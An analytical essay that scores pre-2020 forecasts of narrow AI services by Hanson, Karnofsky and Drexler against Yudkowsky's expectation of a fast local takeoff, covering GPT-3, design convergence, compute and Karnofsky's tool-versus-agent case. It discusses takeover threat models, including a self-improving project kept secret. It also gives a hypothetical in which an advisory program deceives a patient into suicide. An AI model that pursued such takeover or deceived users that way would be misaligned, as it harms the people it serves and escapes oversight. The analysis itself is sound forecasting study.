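# Track record of pre-2020 forecasts that AI would develop as narrow, specialized services

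## What was forecast before 2020 and how it can be scored

Before 2020, several writers expected artificial intelligence (AI) to develop as a large collection of separate tools and services. Many suppliers would build these systems, each would do a limited job, and the whole would improve gradually. The economist Robin Hanson, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky, and Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, each published a version of this view, though they disagreed about much else. All three doubted that one machine would improve itself until it surpassed people at nearly everything and left every other system behind.

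Their expectation fitted the AI of the time. In the 2010s nearly all working systems were narrow AI, meaning that engineers had built or trained each one for a single task or a small family of tasks. One neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set by training) played Go, another translated French, and a third labelled photographs. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described the usual method, which was to collect examples of correct behaviour on a task, train a network to imitate them, and test it on similar examples it had not seen. The paper called the resulting systems "narrow experts rather than competent generalists".

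Specialization looked like the natural path because training a system for a single task worked, while attempts to train one language system on several tasks had brought only modest gains. Radford and colleagues reported that the two most ambitious attempts had used 10 and 17 pairs of a dataset and a training objective. A learning system usually needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalize. If each task counts as one example of doing tasks in general, people would have had to prepare hundreds or thousands of datasets, which looked hopeless. Existing products and engineering practice also favored specialization. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) listed translation, image recognition, speech recognition and internet search as the AI services then in use. He also noted that engineers keep large software manageable by dividing it into modules with separate functions, and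 he expected AI to be built the same way.

### What GPT-3 changed

By 2018 researchers were already training a network on a large body of text (pretraining) and then training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular use (fine-tuning). Many tasks could start from the same pretrained network, but each new task still needed its own labelled dataset, typically of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and its own adjusted copy of the network.

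Radford and colleagues at OpenAI tried to do without the second stage. A single-task system estimates p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. A general system has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence may need to be translated or summarized. A user can state the task in ordinary language, for example by putting the words "translate to french" before the sentence. Web pages already contain many accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as a French phrase with its English meaning beside it. They reasoned that a network that became good enough at predicting text might therefore learn the tasks along the way. To test this, they trained GPT-2, a network with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web documents and published it in February 2019, a month after Drexler's report. GPT-2 could do several tasks without task-specific training,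 but mostly much worse than specialized systems could.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept nearly the same design and raised the number of parameters to 175 billion. They gave the network a written instruction (a prompt), either alone or with some worked examples, usually between 10 and 100, and did not change its weights between tasks. The same network translated, answered trivia questions, added three-digit numbers, unscrambled words and used an invented word correctly after reading its definition once. Models fine-tuned for a single task still did better on many benchmarks, and GPT-3 did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension. But a person could now sometimes get a new task done by writing a request, where before someone had to assemble a dataset and run a training job.

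*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, reports that most observers, including its author, had expected the benefits of size to tail off before models reached GPT-3's size. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) looked back at talks he had given as a machine-learning researcher between about 2018 and 2021. He had thought language models were possibly useful for single tasks such as translation, but never as a general-purpose technology, and he kept that opinion even after GPT-3 came out. The expectation of narrow AI was therefore not limited to a few futurists.

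A general model is one trained model that performs many unrelated tasks. It is also commonly called a foundation model, a term that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) introduced for a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives an economic reason why such models spread across products: they cost so much to build that developers need to reuse them to recover the expense. By 2026, policy discussion was usually about general models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with guidance from over 100 independent experts, is about "general-purpose AI" throughout.

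### Services, tools and agents

The forecasts depend on terms for what a model can do ("narrow" and "general") and for how people use it (such as "service"). An AI service is a bounded task that an AI system performs for a user on request, such as translating a letter. A general model can supply many narrow services, so the spread of services does not show that the models behind them are narrow.

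The terms "tool" and "agent" come from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a small research organization that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. In his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The tool then presents the result in a form a person can use, while the agent carries the action out. "Agent" now means a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. This is broader than Karnofsky's sense, which was a program that seeks to maximize a single overriding quantity. A system that books a holiday unsupervised need not do that.

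### The forecasts in order of date

- 2008: Hanson, in a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, expected many AI projects and the economy around them to improve together, with no single project racing ahead.
- 2008, in the same debate: Hanson thought that brain emulations, or "ems" (computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would), were slightly more likely to come first than AI that people write by hand.
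- 2011 and 2012: Karnofsky argued, in a telephone conversation with the donor Jaan Tallinn that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited into a transcript and then in his critique of the Singularity Institute, that advanced AI would by default work as a tool.
- Mid-2010s: other writers compared future AI to electricity, a utility that customers would buy by the amount they used, and some expected narrow AI to last for decades.
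- January 2019: Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which general intelligence belongs to a whole collection of services, including the service of developing new ones.
- January 2019, in the same report: Drexler expected AI to take over the work of AI research one task at a time.
- Late 2010s: Hanson expected machines to replace human labour slowly, a view he later backed with a bet on the revenue of language models.

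The rival expectation came mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate. He expected a local takeoff, nicknamed "FOOM" in the debate, in which one project's abilities would rise rapidly and leave all others far behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes his definition of "fast" as "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The forecasts in the list should be compared with a rival set like this, because nearly any set of vague claims will look prescient when judged alone.

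Few of these authors gave dates or probabilities. Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century but would not be much more exact; Yudkowsky summed up his position as "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". Karnofsky gave a probability of more than 90% in 2012, but it concerned the danger of switching on a supposedly "Friendly" superhuman agent. He gave no probability or date for tool AI. Drexler wrote that his model of research automation made no assumption about the pace of automation or the order in which particular tasks would be automated. Because most of these forecasts have no deadline, events from 2020 to 2026 can count for or against them but cannot finally settle them.

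### How to score a claim

Some statements in these texts are proposals or conditional claims rather than forecasts. Events cannot refute a proposal, because it describes what people ought to do, not what will happen. A conditional claim describes what will happen if something else happens first, so it cannot be scored until that condition is met.

Karnofsky and Drexler often mixed forecasts with proposals or claims about engineering. Karnofsky wrote that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. This is a forecast, conditional on somebody building such a computer. He also held that tools are safer than agents, which supports a proposal to build tools. That proposal could be sound even if every company built agents. Drexler acknowledged the mixture in his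 workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), which are labeled "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". In the full report he wrote that services of different kinds "will or readily could be" developed as substantially distinct systems. The word "will" makes this a forecast, but "readily could" adds a claim about engineering that could be true even if nobody developed them that way.

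*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* offers a good test for the forecasts themselves. It asks who would have been more surprised by the following years, a reader who believed Yudkowsky or one who believed Hanson. The review applies this test to a single collection of the two men's texts, to avoid picking out only the good or the bad predictions, and skips questions on which little evidence has come in. Its author still describes searching 700 pages of argument for clear predictions as painful.

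Probabilities make it possible to calculate how strongly an outcome favours one view over another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an event had a probability of 0.1 under the first view and 0.5 under the second. If the event happens, it favours the second view by a factor of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now put the odds at 5 to 1 for the second, a probability of about 83%. Someone who had started at 10 to 1 for the first view should still prefer it, at 2 to 1. If the event does not happen, it favours the first view by a factor of only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, because the event had just an even chance under the second view.

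The example also shows why a hesitant forecast loses little credit when it turns out wrong. Hanson put ems only slightly ahead of hand-written AI, so the review counts the later success of AI as a small point for Yudkowsky. These factors should be multiplied only when each event adds new information, and a second general model is much less surprising to someone who has already seen the first.

Since none of the authors supplied a full set of numbers, any factor for a real claim is a rough judgement. It also answers a different question from whether the claim came true, because an author can be wrong and still have been less wrong than his rival. Four verdicts cover the question of truth, and each applies to a single claim, never to an author as a whole:

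- Failed: events have contradicted the claim.
- Partly held: one part of the claim came true and another part, which a reader can state separately, did not.
- Held so far: events up to late 2026 fit the claim, but it reaches further into the future and could still fail.
- Unresolved: the condition has not come about, or the evidence is too thin or too mixed to decide.

How much we learn from scoring a forecast depends on its wording. Drexler used "service" so broadly that it covered both beating Go masters and the steering guidance that one part of a self-driving car passes to another. A single superhuman machine that answered requests would also provide services in this sense. If the claim "AI will provide services" has a probability of 0.99 under every view (again an invented number), its coming true favours none of them, since the likelihood ratio between any two is 0.99/0.99 = 1.

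The claim "Each service will have its own trained model" is better scored against the hope behind GPT-2, that one model could learn many tasks from text, than against local takeoff, because Yudkowsky's definition of local takeoff leaves open what AI products would look like beforehand. To illustrate with invented figures, the claim might have a probability of 0.7 if AI develops by specialization and 0.2 if general models take over. If the claim comes true, that favours specialization by a factor of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and if it proves false, that favours general models by a factor of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7.

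Checking such a claim requires counting trained models, not products, because a company can sell translation, programming help and legal drafting under three names and run them all on one network with different prompts. Fine-tuned copies are an intermediate case, since each has its own weights but most of its ability comes from training that all the copies share.

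## Hanson's forecast that AI progress would be spread across many projects

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for about a month on Overcoming Bias over whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. They debated the question again in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, some of the comments and a transcript of the live debate.

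Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machines would eventually do much of the world's mental work, and both expected an economy full of such machines to grow very fast. Hanson also accepted that Yudkowsky might be right about a sudden takeover by one project, which in 2011 he called a small chance that somebody ought to be working on. They disagreed about how small the chance was because they disagreed about where improvements in AI would come from and whether a project could keep them to itself.

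### Why Hanson expected shared progress

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making tools. It plans to keep its main improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was that of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would improve one another. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Engelbart had the key ideas long before others did, but they gave him no runaway lead. Hanson argued that useful tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually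 accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

Hanson found the same pattern in economic history. The arrival of humans, of farming and of industry each raised the world's growth rate enormously, but the first movers gained less each time. Early humans displaced their rivals. Farming spread about half by farmers taking over territory and half by their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh had an early start in the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world, because it needed trading partners and other places could imitate it. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong comparison, and that the next big change would look more like the first appearance of human intelligence.

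To apply the pattern to AI, Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its few most important and least modular features, from its content, its many small, separable ones. He counted both facts and good expectations about what deserves attention as content. Hanson argued that if AI improves mainly by accumulating content, and developers share it through common standards, the whole industry can grow quickly, but it becomes "pretty hard to imagine one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others".

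Hanson also made a rough estimate of how much a single project would have to improve to overpower the world. If it found twenty deep insights in a row, and each doubled its effectiveness and so helped it find the next, its total gain would be 2^20, or about a million. Hanson thought a project that started out insignificant would need a gain of more than 10^20, or over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky did not accept the 10^20 figure for a single week. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it acquired nanotechnology, and more after that.

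Hanson's most useful contribution for scoring purposes was a list of conditions that determine how far the best competitor in any field will beat the others. The gap is wider when resources are unequal or a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrower when information leaks or competitors share standards or rely on one another's parts. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added others, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. He focused mostly on that kind of feedback.

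### Why Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead

Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback with a bond that pays a fixed amount of interest each year. If the owner spends the interest, the total collected after t years is y = m·t, which grows linearly. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, each year's interest depends on the total already accumulated, so dy/dt = m·y and the total grows exponentially, as y = e^(mt). Human knowledge has compounded in a roughly similar way, but the brains that produce it have stayed the same. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would remove that fixed element, since its discoveries could then improve those methods.

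Eliezer Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve the equations describing an AI that improves itself. He expected self-improvement either to run out quickly or to take off, because steady growth in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. As an example of running out, he gave Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. Eurisko modified some of its own rules, used the better rules to make a few further changes, and then stalled. Hanson replied that economies contain many things that speed each other up, and that dozens of these loops usually add up to ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

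That part of the dispute concerns AI systems that do AI research. The claims in the other half of Yudkowsky's argument are easier to score. For one project to take off alone, its gains have to stay inside it, and he thought they would because AI projects in 2008 all had different designs. Two programs that each learned about apples would store what they had learned in different internal forms, "effectively written in a different language", even if they ran the same code. Selling an improvement in one program's code to the owner of another would be about as hard as sharing what the program had learned. Each system would therefore do its own learning and compound its own gains.

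In 2011 Yudkowsky used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", to describe the outcome he thought likely. A small team would add some deep insights of its own to the published ones, work in private for a while, and produce an AI that could reprogram itself.

### Cyc and the need for human knowledge

Hanson was most clearly wrong about Cyc, which Lenat turned to after Eurisko. Cyc was meant to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand. It stores the facts in a logical notation, for example by linking "Bob" to "engineer" through the relation "works as", and a reasoning program draws conclusions from them. Lenat had decided that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and Hanson found this plausible. He praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and wrote that, if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought,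 "I'd expect serious AI attempts to import Cyc's knowledge".

Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He suggested testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while he thought Cyc might still do a little counting and logic. Hanson objected that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation.

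The forecast failed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that the most advanced AI systems don't need Cyc's contents, and by 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might hold too little information or hold it in the wrong format. He had also hedged in 2008, writing that Cyc gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI "anytime soon", so the failure counts against him less than it would against a real enthusiast. But he was still wrong in 2008 about where to look for progress.

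The broader idea behind Hanson's interest in Cyc proved more accurate. He thought a machine would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", because one that had to rediscover everything would stay far behind the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind could manage with much less, learning at first from a small group of programmers and later from a large pool of electronic data.

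In 2017 Yudkowsky claimed AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because it learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games and played better without them. Hanson called this a very small piece of evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* adds some facts on Hanson's side. DeepMind's later StarCraft II program needed human data to get started, and GPT-4 and similar models learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written. The paper on Google's language model PaLM 2 lists 18 authors for work on data, more than it lists for architecture.

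The review still calls the two men's statements too vague for either to claim victory here. That seems a little too cautious, because the claim that broadly capable AI would need to inherit human knowledge has held so far. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own training data by playing itself. Most human work lacks these features, and the general models that now do some of it were first trained on human text.

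Hanson was wrong about how the inheritance would happen. He wrote in 2008 that creating human-level intelligence "by just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy". GPT-3 was a long way from human-level intelligence, but its developers fed an enormous amount of fairly raw text into one mathematical design and got much further than a reader of that sentence would have expected.

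### Common designs and borrowed parts

Yudkowsky's scenario of a single leading project depended on AI designs staying incompatible. Hanson expected them to converge, on general economic grounds. He wrote that most new technologies first come "in a dizzying variety of styles" and then settle on one, as people learn what works and being different becomes a disadvantage. He thought the variety Yudkowsky saw at conferences came from visionaries and academics, who had little reason to make their systems compatible, and he expected commercial developers to try much harder to match standards.

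This forecast has held so far. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that AI developers settled on neural networks and, to a very great degree, on one architecture, the transformer, which GPT-2 and GPT-3 use.

Once designs had converged, learned content turned out to be easy to move between systems. In 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether there was a standard store of such content that developers could buy and plug into a new system. There was none at the time, but pretrained networks now fill that role. Developers routinely build other applications on top of a text model such as BERT or a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They can adapt a language model to handle images without enormous difficulty. When two image generators share a design and training data and differ only in their fine-tuning, averaging their weights can produce a sensible blend of the two. This averaging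 takes very little work, whereas Yudkowsky had allowed that programs built alike by the same people might share what they learned "with a fair amount of work".

He made the same argument about improvements in design. If projects remained as incompatible as they were in 2008, he wrote, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread". In 2011 he compared AI projects to species, whose members share genes only with each other. By then he accepted that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques, but he kept his general position. According to the review, an improvement to the transformer can now help with speech recognition, language modelling and image analysis at once. Hanson's forecast that improvements would spread between projects has also held so far.

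Two qualifications apply to both results. First, people did the sharing, whereas part of the 2008 argument was about AI systems trading directly with each other. According to the review, no AI systems in 2023 were agent-like enough to do that. Second, companies with leading models often keep the weights secret, so rivals have to learn from published methods, leaks or weights that others release.

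Yudkowsky could point out that he was describing the field as it stood. He wrote that things might go differently in future, but that it was "up to you to make that case". Hanson made the case three days later, and it was correct.

### Computing power and the number of insights

The basement scenario also required AI to run on modest equipment. Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as formidable as a human one, though he called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it". He thought the brain was badly designed by evolution and that its slow neurons must waste a great deal of effort. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggested to him that the important difference was in their design.

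In another post, Yudkowsky described several plans for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to work out how many operations a brain performs each second, raise the money for a supercomputer that can match it, and run the most advanced neural network available. He conceded that two other plans, copying a brain in detail and simulating evolution, would eventually work with enough resources. He made no such concession for the supercomputer plan, which is closest to what the leading AI companies later did. Part of his complaint was about safety, because people who do not understand their own system cannot predict that it will behave well. The success of large neural networks does not refute this concern.

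Hanson wrote less about hardware, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". This roughly describes what followed. The neural network boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system. It was trained on graphics processors, which made it possible to train a much larger network than before in about a week. From then until 2020, the computing power spent on training runs doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of about 65,000. GPT-3, a greatly enlarged GPT-2, also fits his description.

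Hanson's claim that progress would depend heavily on hardware has held so far, while Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware" has not. Yudkowsky's separate desktop estimate remains unresolved. It concerns what an ideal designer could achieve, so companies' use of enormous computers does not refute it. He later attributed the reliance on computing power to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". He may be right, but a forecast of AI progress has to account for those limitations.

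Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky thought hardware alone was enough, but they disagreed about how many new ideas AI would need. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that it would take about ten more insights as big as Judea Pearl's work on causality. He based this on reading Pearl and an encyclopedia of cognitive science. Hanson expected progress to come mostly from many small contributions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4 as an improvement on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which fits Hanson's view. The transformer fits Yudkowsky's view, since it is a compact idea that helped with many problems. The question is unresolved because nobody has a rule for what counts as one insight.

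### The 2023 review and the argument over GPT-3

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous reviewer 1a3orn worded each prediction so that Yudkowsky affirmed it and Hanson denied it, and mostly included predictions that the book repeats in several places. Five seemed fairly easy to judge. The review gives Hanson the three on the exchange of learned content, the spread of improvements and the importance of computing power, and gives Yudkowsky the two on Cyc and on AI arriving before brain emulations. 1a3orn concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, but thinks a reader who weighted the topics differently could defend anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson.

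The three-to-two count somewhat overstates Hanson's record. Learned content and improvements both became easy to share because developers had settled on similar designs, so his second win there adds little information to the first. Yudkowsky's win on emulations also counts for little, because Hanson's forecast was so hesitant. Each man won one of the two remaining questions, Cyc and computing power. 1a3orn gives more weight to computing power, which seems right, since Cyc was a single project and the growth of computing power affected nearly every AI system of the period.

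1a3orn skimmed the parts of the book that seemed irrelevant and warns that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* may omit important statements. A reader commented on the article that if informed people still argue about how a prediction turned out, it may never have been a clear prediction. In 2008 Hanson similarly complained that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions lacked probabilities, but Hanson and Yudkowsky seldom gave any either.

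1a3orn also draws a lesson about method. Hanson preferred to reason from ideas that economists had already tested on other subjects, and he based his predictions about convergence and sharing on them. Yudkowsky based his predictions about computing power on brain sizes and human evolution, and most of them were wrong. With so few cases, this is only mild support for Hanson's method, which did not prevent him from misjudging Cyc.

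Yudkowsky disputes that he came off worse. In a later discussion with the researcher Richard Ngo, he said that "Robin did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". He recalled arguing that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", so general ability should carry over from one subject to another, and he recalled Hanson expecting AI to need separate training in each. He said GPT-3 was simpler in design and more general than even he had argued for. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the car-design argument.

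In the book, Yudkowsky wrote that a machine with humanlike ability in only one field would be like a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He doubted that anyone could replace a human in a single demanding job, such as biology research, without building something that could learn many other jobs too. He was predicting breadth, and general models fit that prediction much better than a collection of single-purpose programs would. But he did not say there that the design would be simple, and in the same passage he described the brain as a set of specialized parts that pass information to one another. By his own account, GPT-3 went beyond what he had argued, so a reader who believed him in 2008 would also have been surprised by it, though less than one who expected a separate system for every subject.

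Hanson's forecast about specialization is harder to establish than Yudkowsky's later remark suggests. The book's description of a future with many AIs, each competent only in "the special domains for which that AI was crafted/trained", comes from Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view, and Yudkowsky warned that he might have got it mostly wrong. In his reply, Hanson quoted and defended the part about AIs trading knowledge, but he left out the part about specialized AIs and neither accepted nor rejected it.

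Hanson's own posts portray the mind as a collection of many parts. In 2010 he compared it to a city, and argued that nobody can redesign a city well from scratch because a good one depends mostly on "getting lots of details right". If he meant that engineers would have to build many separate modules and fit them together, the claim failed, because training a single network on text produced systems that perform many tasks. He may have meant only that a capable mind contains a vast number of details. That claim is compatible with a network as large as GPT-3, but also with almost any other design.

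Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has also criticized Yudkowsky's record, had a mixed view of Hanson's. He faulted Hanson over Cyc and for what he saw as too much faith in having lots of different modules, and he did not want to defend the idea that Hanson had performed brilliantly. But he thought Hanson was closer to being right about the central importance of computing power and data. He also thought Yudkowsky's arguments had been too weak to justify much confidence in a scenario where a team in a basement creates a world-conquering AI on the computers of the 2000s.

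### Leads and lags since 2024

The two men cared more about whether a single project would leave all the others behind than about any of these side predictions. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. No developer kept and widened its lead during this period, as a runaway project would have, so Hanson's forecast has held so far.

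There are fewer serious competitors than Hanson seemed to expect, though. He had imagined "a large community of AI developers" with customers and common standards. Such a community exists, and its members contribute research, software and open models. But a leading model takes so much computing power to train that only a few firms can afford to compete for first place. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* noted in 2023 that even a comparatively frugal start-up had to buy machines that would have outclassed every supercomputer of 2008. Hanson's forecast therefore partly held, in that many people contribute to progress, but the lead passes among only a handful of companies.

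Hanson's list of competitive factors fits this outcome quite well. Unequal resources widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, and a firm that can turn its winnings into more hardware has a cumulative advantage. Similar designs and leaked information narrow the gap, and among the richest firms they have been strong enough to keep leads short. That could change if one firm came to own most of the world's computing power, or if the others could no longer learn how its models worked, and Hanson's reasoning would then predict longer leads. The concentration of progress among the richest firms does not vindicate the basement scenario, because it comes from a need for hardware that Yudkowsky had discounted.

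Yudkowsky said in advance that it would count against him "to some degree" if programmers with only partial insight built a mind that did a number of tasks well but could not improve itself, and then improved it fairly smoothly, perhaps to average human ability. He thought this unlikely. Progress since GPT-3 has looked a good deal like it, at least until AI systems began to do some of the research themselves. It is still unresolved whether he was right to rule out a further stage, in which such a mind passes the cleverest people and keeps improving smoothly without ever exploding in ability.

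Short leads are weaker evidence against a future takeoff than they might appear. Yudkowsky's fast takeoff lasts weeks or hours, so a project with a seven-week lead might complete one if self-improvement ever worked at that speed. He also thought his argument would hold if the rise took two years. Hanson answered that a visible AI would then give the world a year to destroy it, and Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for so long "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". A project kept secret in this way would be missing from any comparison of who is ahead.

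Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that a later kind of AI could still let one project jump ahead of the others. He did not dispute the record of language models, but thought it revealed little about their successors. The sharing that Hanson predicted works because competitors build similar systems. A group that found a very different and much better design might have little to learn from its rivals, who would need time to copy it. If the new design also ran on modest hardware, the large firms' computing power would give them less protection.

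Hanson's supporters can reply that the transformer was also a new and better design, and it spread across the whole field, so his theory suggests that its successor would spread too. This reply assumes that others can copy a design faster than an AI can improve itself, which was true of the transformer because people made all the improvements. Yudkowsky's forecast of a local takeoff remains unresolved.

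## Karnofsky's case for tool AI that advises rather than acts

Yudkowsky's local takeoff requires an AI that acts on its own, at least by rewriting its own program. Karnofsky questioned that assumption in May 2011, when he asked Tallinn, who defended the Singularity Institute's work, why a computer that could calculate the results of different actions shouldn't just report them instead of acting.

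Tallinn at first suspected that Karnofsky's tool AI was narrow. He wrote that it would seem safe either because it fell well short of people at something crucial, such as programming, or because the two of them were imagining it only on limited jobs. Karnofsky answered that it did not have to be narrow. His forecast is therefore about how much a system does without a person, so the breadth of GPT-3 and its successors does not count against it.

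### How the tool would work

In an email that Karnofsky and Tallinn published with the rest of their exchange, Karnofsky wrote the tool out as a short program. It turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. It then goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each from a fixed set of data, scores the outcome, and remembers the action if it beats the best so far. In mathematical terms, the program finds

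a* = argmax U(f(a, D)),

which is the action a whose predicted outcome f(a, D), given the data D, has the highest score U. The program's last line is report(a*). An agent would have execute(a*) there instead.

Karnofsky thought only the prediction function f would have to exceed what people and computers could do in 2011. He expected researchers to work out how humans make predictions and then run the same method on better hardware with more data. The reporting step, like the display in Google Maps, would break the best plan into parts and show what was likely to happen at each stage. A user who disliked the plan could change the request and run the program again.

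The safety argument appears in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of part of his 2012 critique. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank a bad answer first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery, because it isn't programmed to maximize anything in the world. He contrasted such a tool with the "oracle" that the Singularity Institute's writers usually discussed, an AI with its own goals that people keep locked in a box. Still, in 2011 he called a tool "enormously dangerous", because a greedy owner could use it to design weapons and take over the world.

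Critics also argued that a good planner would need to gather information, which is a form of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. He allowed that programmers could later let it skip human review of steps that had proved reliable, which would gradually make it more like an agent.

### What he predicted and what he proposed

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, an earlier attempt to score Karnofsky, treats his statement that a tool should be the "default picture" of AGI as a relatively concrete prediction. He was more concrete in his emails. On 22 June 2011, Tallinn listed the claims Karnofsky would have to show, starting with the claim that the first AGI was overwhelmingly likely to be a tool. Karnofsky replied, "I do think this." He reasoned that nearly all software so far had worked as a partner that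 makes suggestions, and that people only connect software to something that acts once they are "very confident in the safety of doing so".

Tallinn then summarized Karnofsky's position as being more than 99% confident that the first AGI would be a tool, would have no side effects and would not help to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability below 10%, because too many things had to be true at once. Karnofsky replied that the summary wasn't exactly his view, and that anyone can reword a prediction as a long chain of conditions. He thought it most likely that narrow AI would make the Singularity Institute's work irrelevant before AGI existed. He also saw a strong possibility that the whole discussion would look silly in 50 years. He gave most of the remaining probability for AGI to tools.

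His forecast was therefore confident only if an AGI scenario of the kind they were discussing came about. If, to use invented numbers, he gave such scenarios a 20% probability, and a 90% probability that the AGI would then be a tool, the probability of a tool AGI would be 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%.

Karnofsky also expected in the exchange that a person working with a computer would surpass human ability in each field before a computer did so alone. He expected many revolutionary narrow AIs before AGI, such as a "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy. He thought developers would use an early AGI in clearly safe ways, for instance by asking it to suggest improvements and then considering them, and would be unlikely to give it an open-ended task with full authority to act.

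Karnofsky's proposal to build tools doesn't depend on these forecasts. He later became more worried about AI in general, and *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) lists the risks from advanced AI as one of the three. He had once guessed that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. After getting to know AI researchers better, he gave up that guess about the experts' reasons, which was separate from the forecast about what people would build.

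### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, did not claim that a tool was impossible or even that it was the wrong choice. He made one argument about safety and another about what developers would do by default. The safety argument has three premises:

1. A program that solves hard problems can't examine every possible action, so its answer depends on its shortcuts as well as on the user's goal.
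2. The full reasoning behind an answer may be too long for a person to follow, so the program also has to choose what to tell the user.
3. Whatever measure it uses to choose an explanation may give a high score to a harmful one.

He concluded that a system that only gives advice would need much the same safety work as an agent.

For the first premise, Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps can't check all routes. If its designers use a common fast search method, they can guarantee only that the route is no more than a known factor longer than the best one. For the second, he described asking the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, when a truthful answer would be a tree of billions of positions. For the third, a commenter gave the example of a patient who asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die soon,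 because it predicts that he will then kill himself, which removes the disease at no cost.

These are good objections to the program in Karnofsky's email, which loops over "all possible actions" and leaves explanation to a function called report, but they don't show that companies would prefer agents. To argue that, Yudkowsky used examples of ordinary automation. A computer moves data around its memory without user approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the small part of software that requires their input and overlook the rest. His second premise was that human advice usually isn't worthwhile, so developers include it mainly for tasks that people can do and machines still can't. He concluded that nobody should expect advanced AI to remain an adviser by default.

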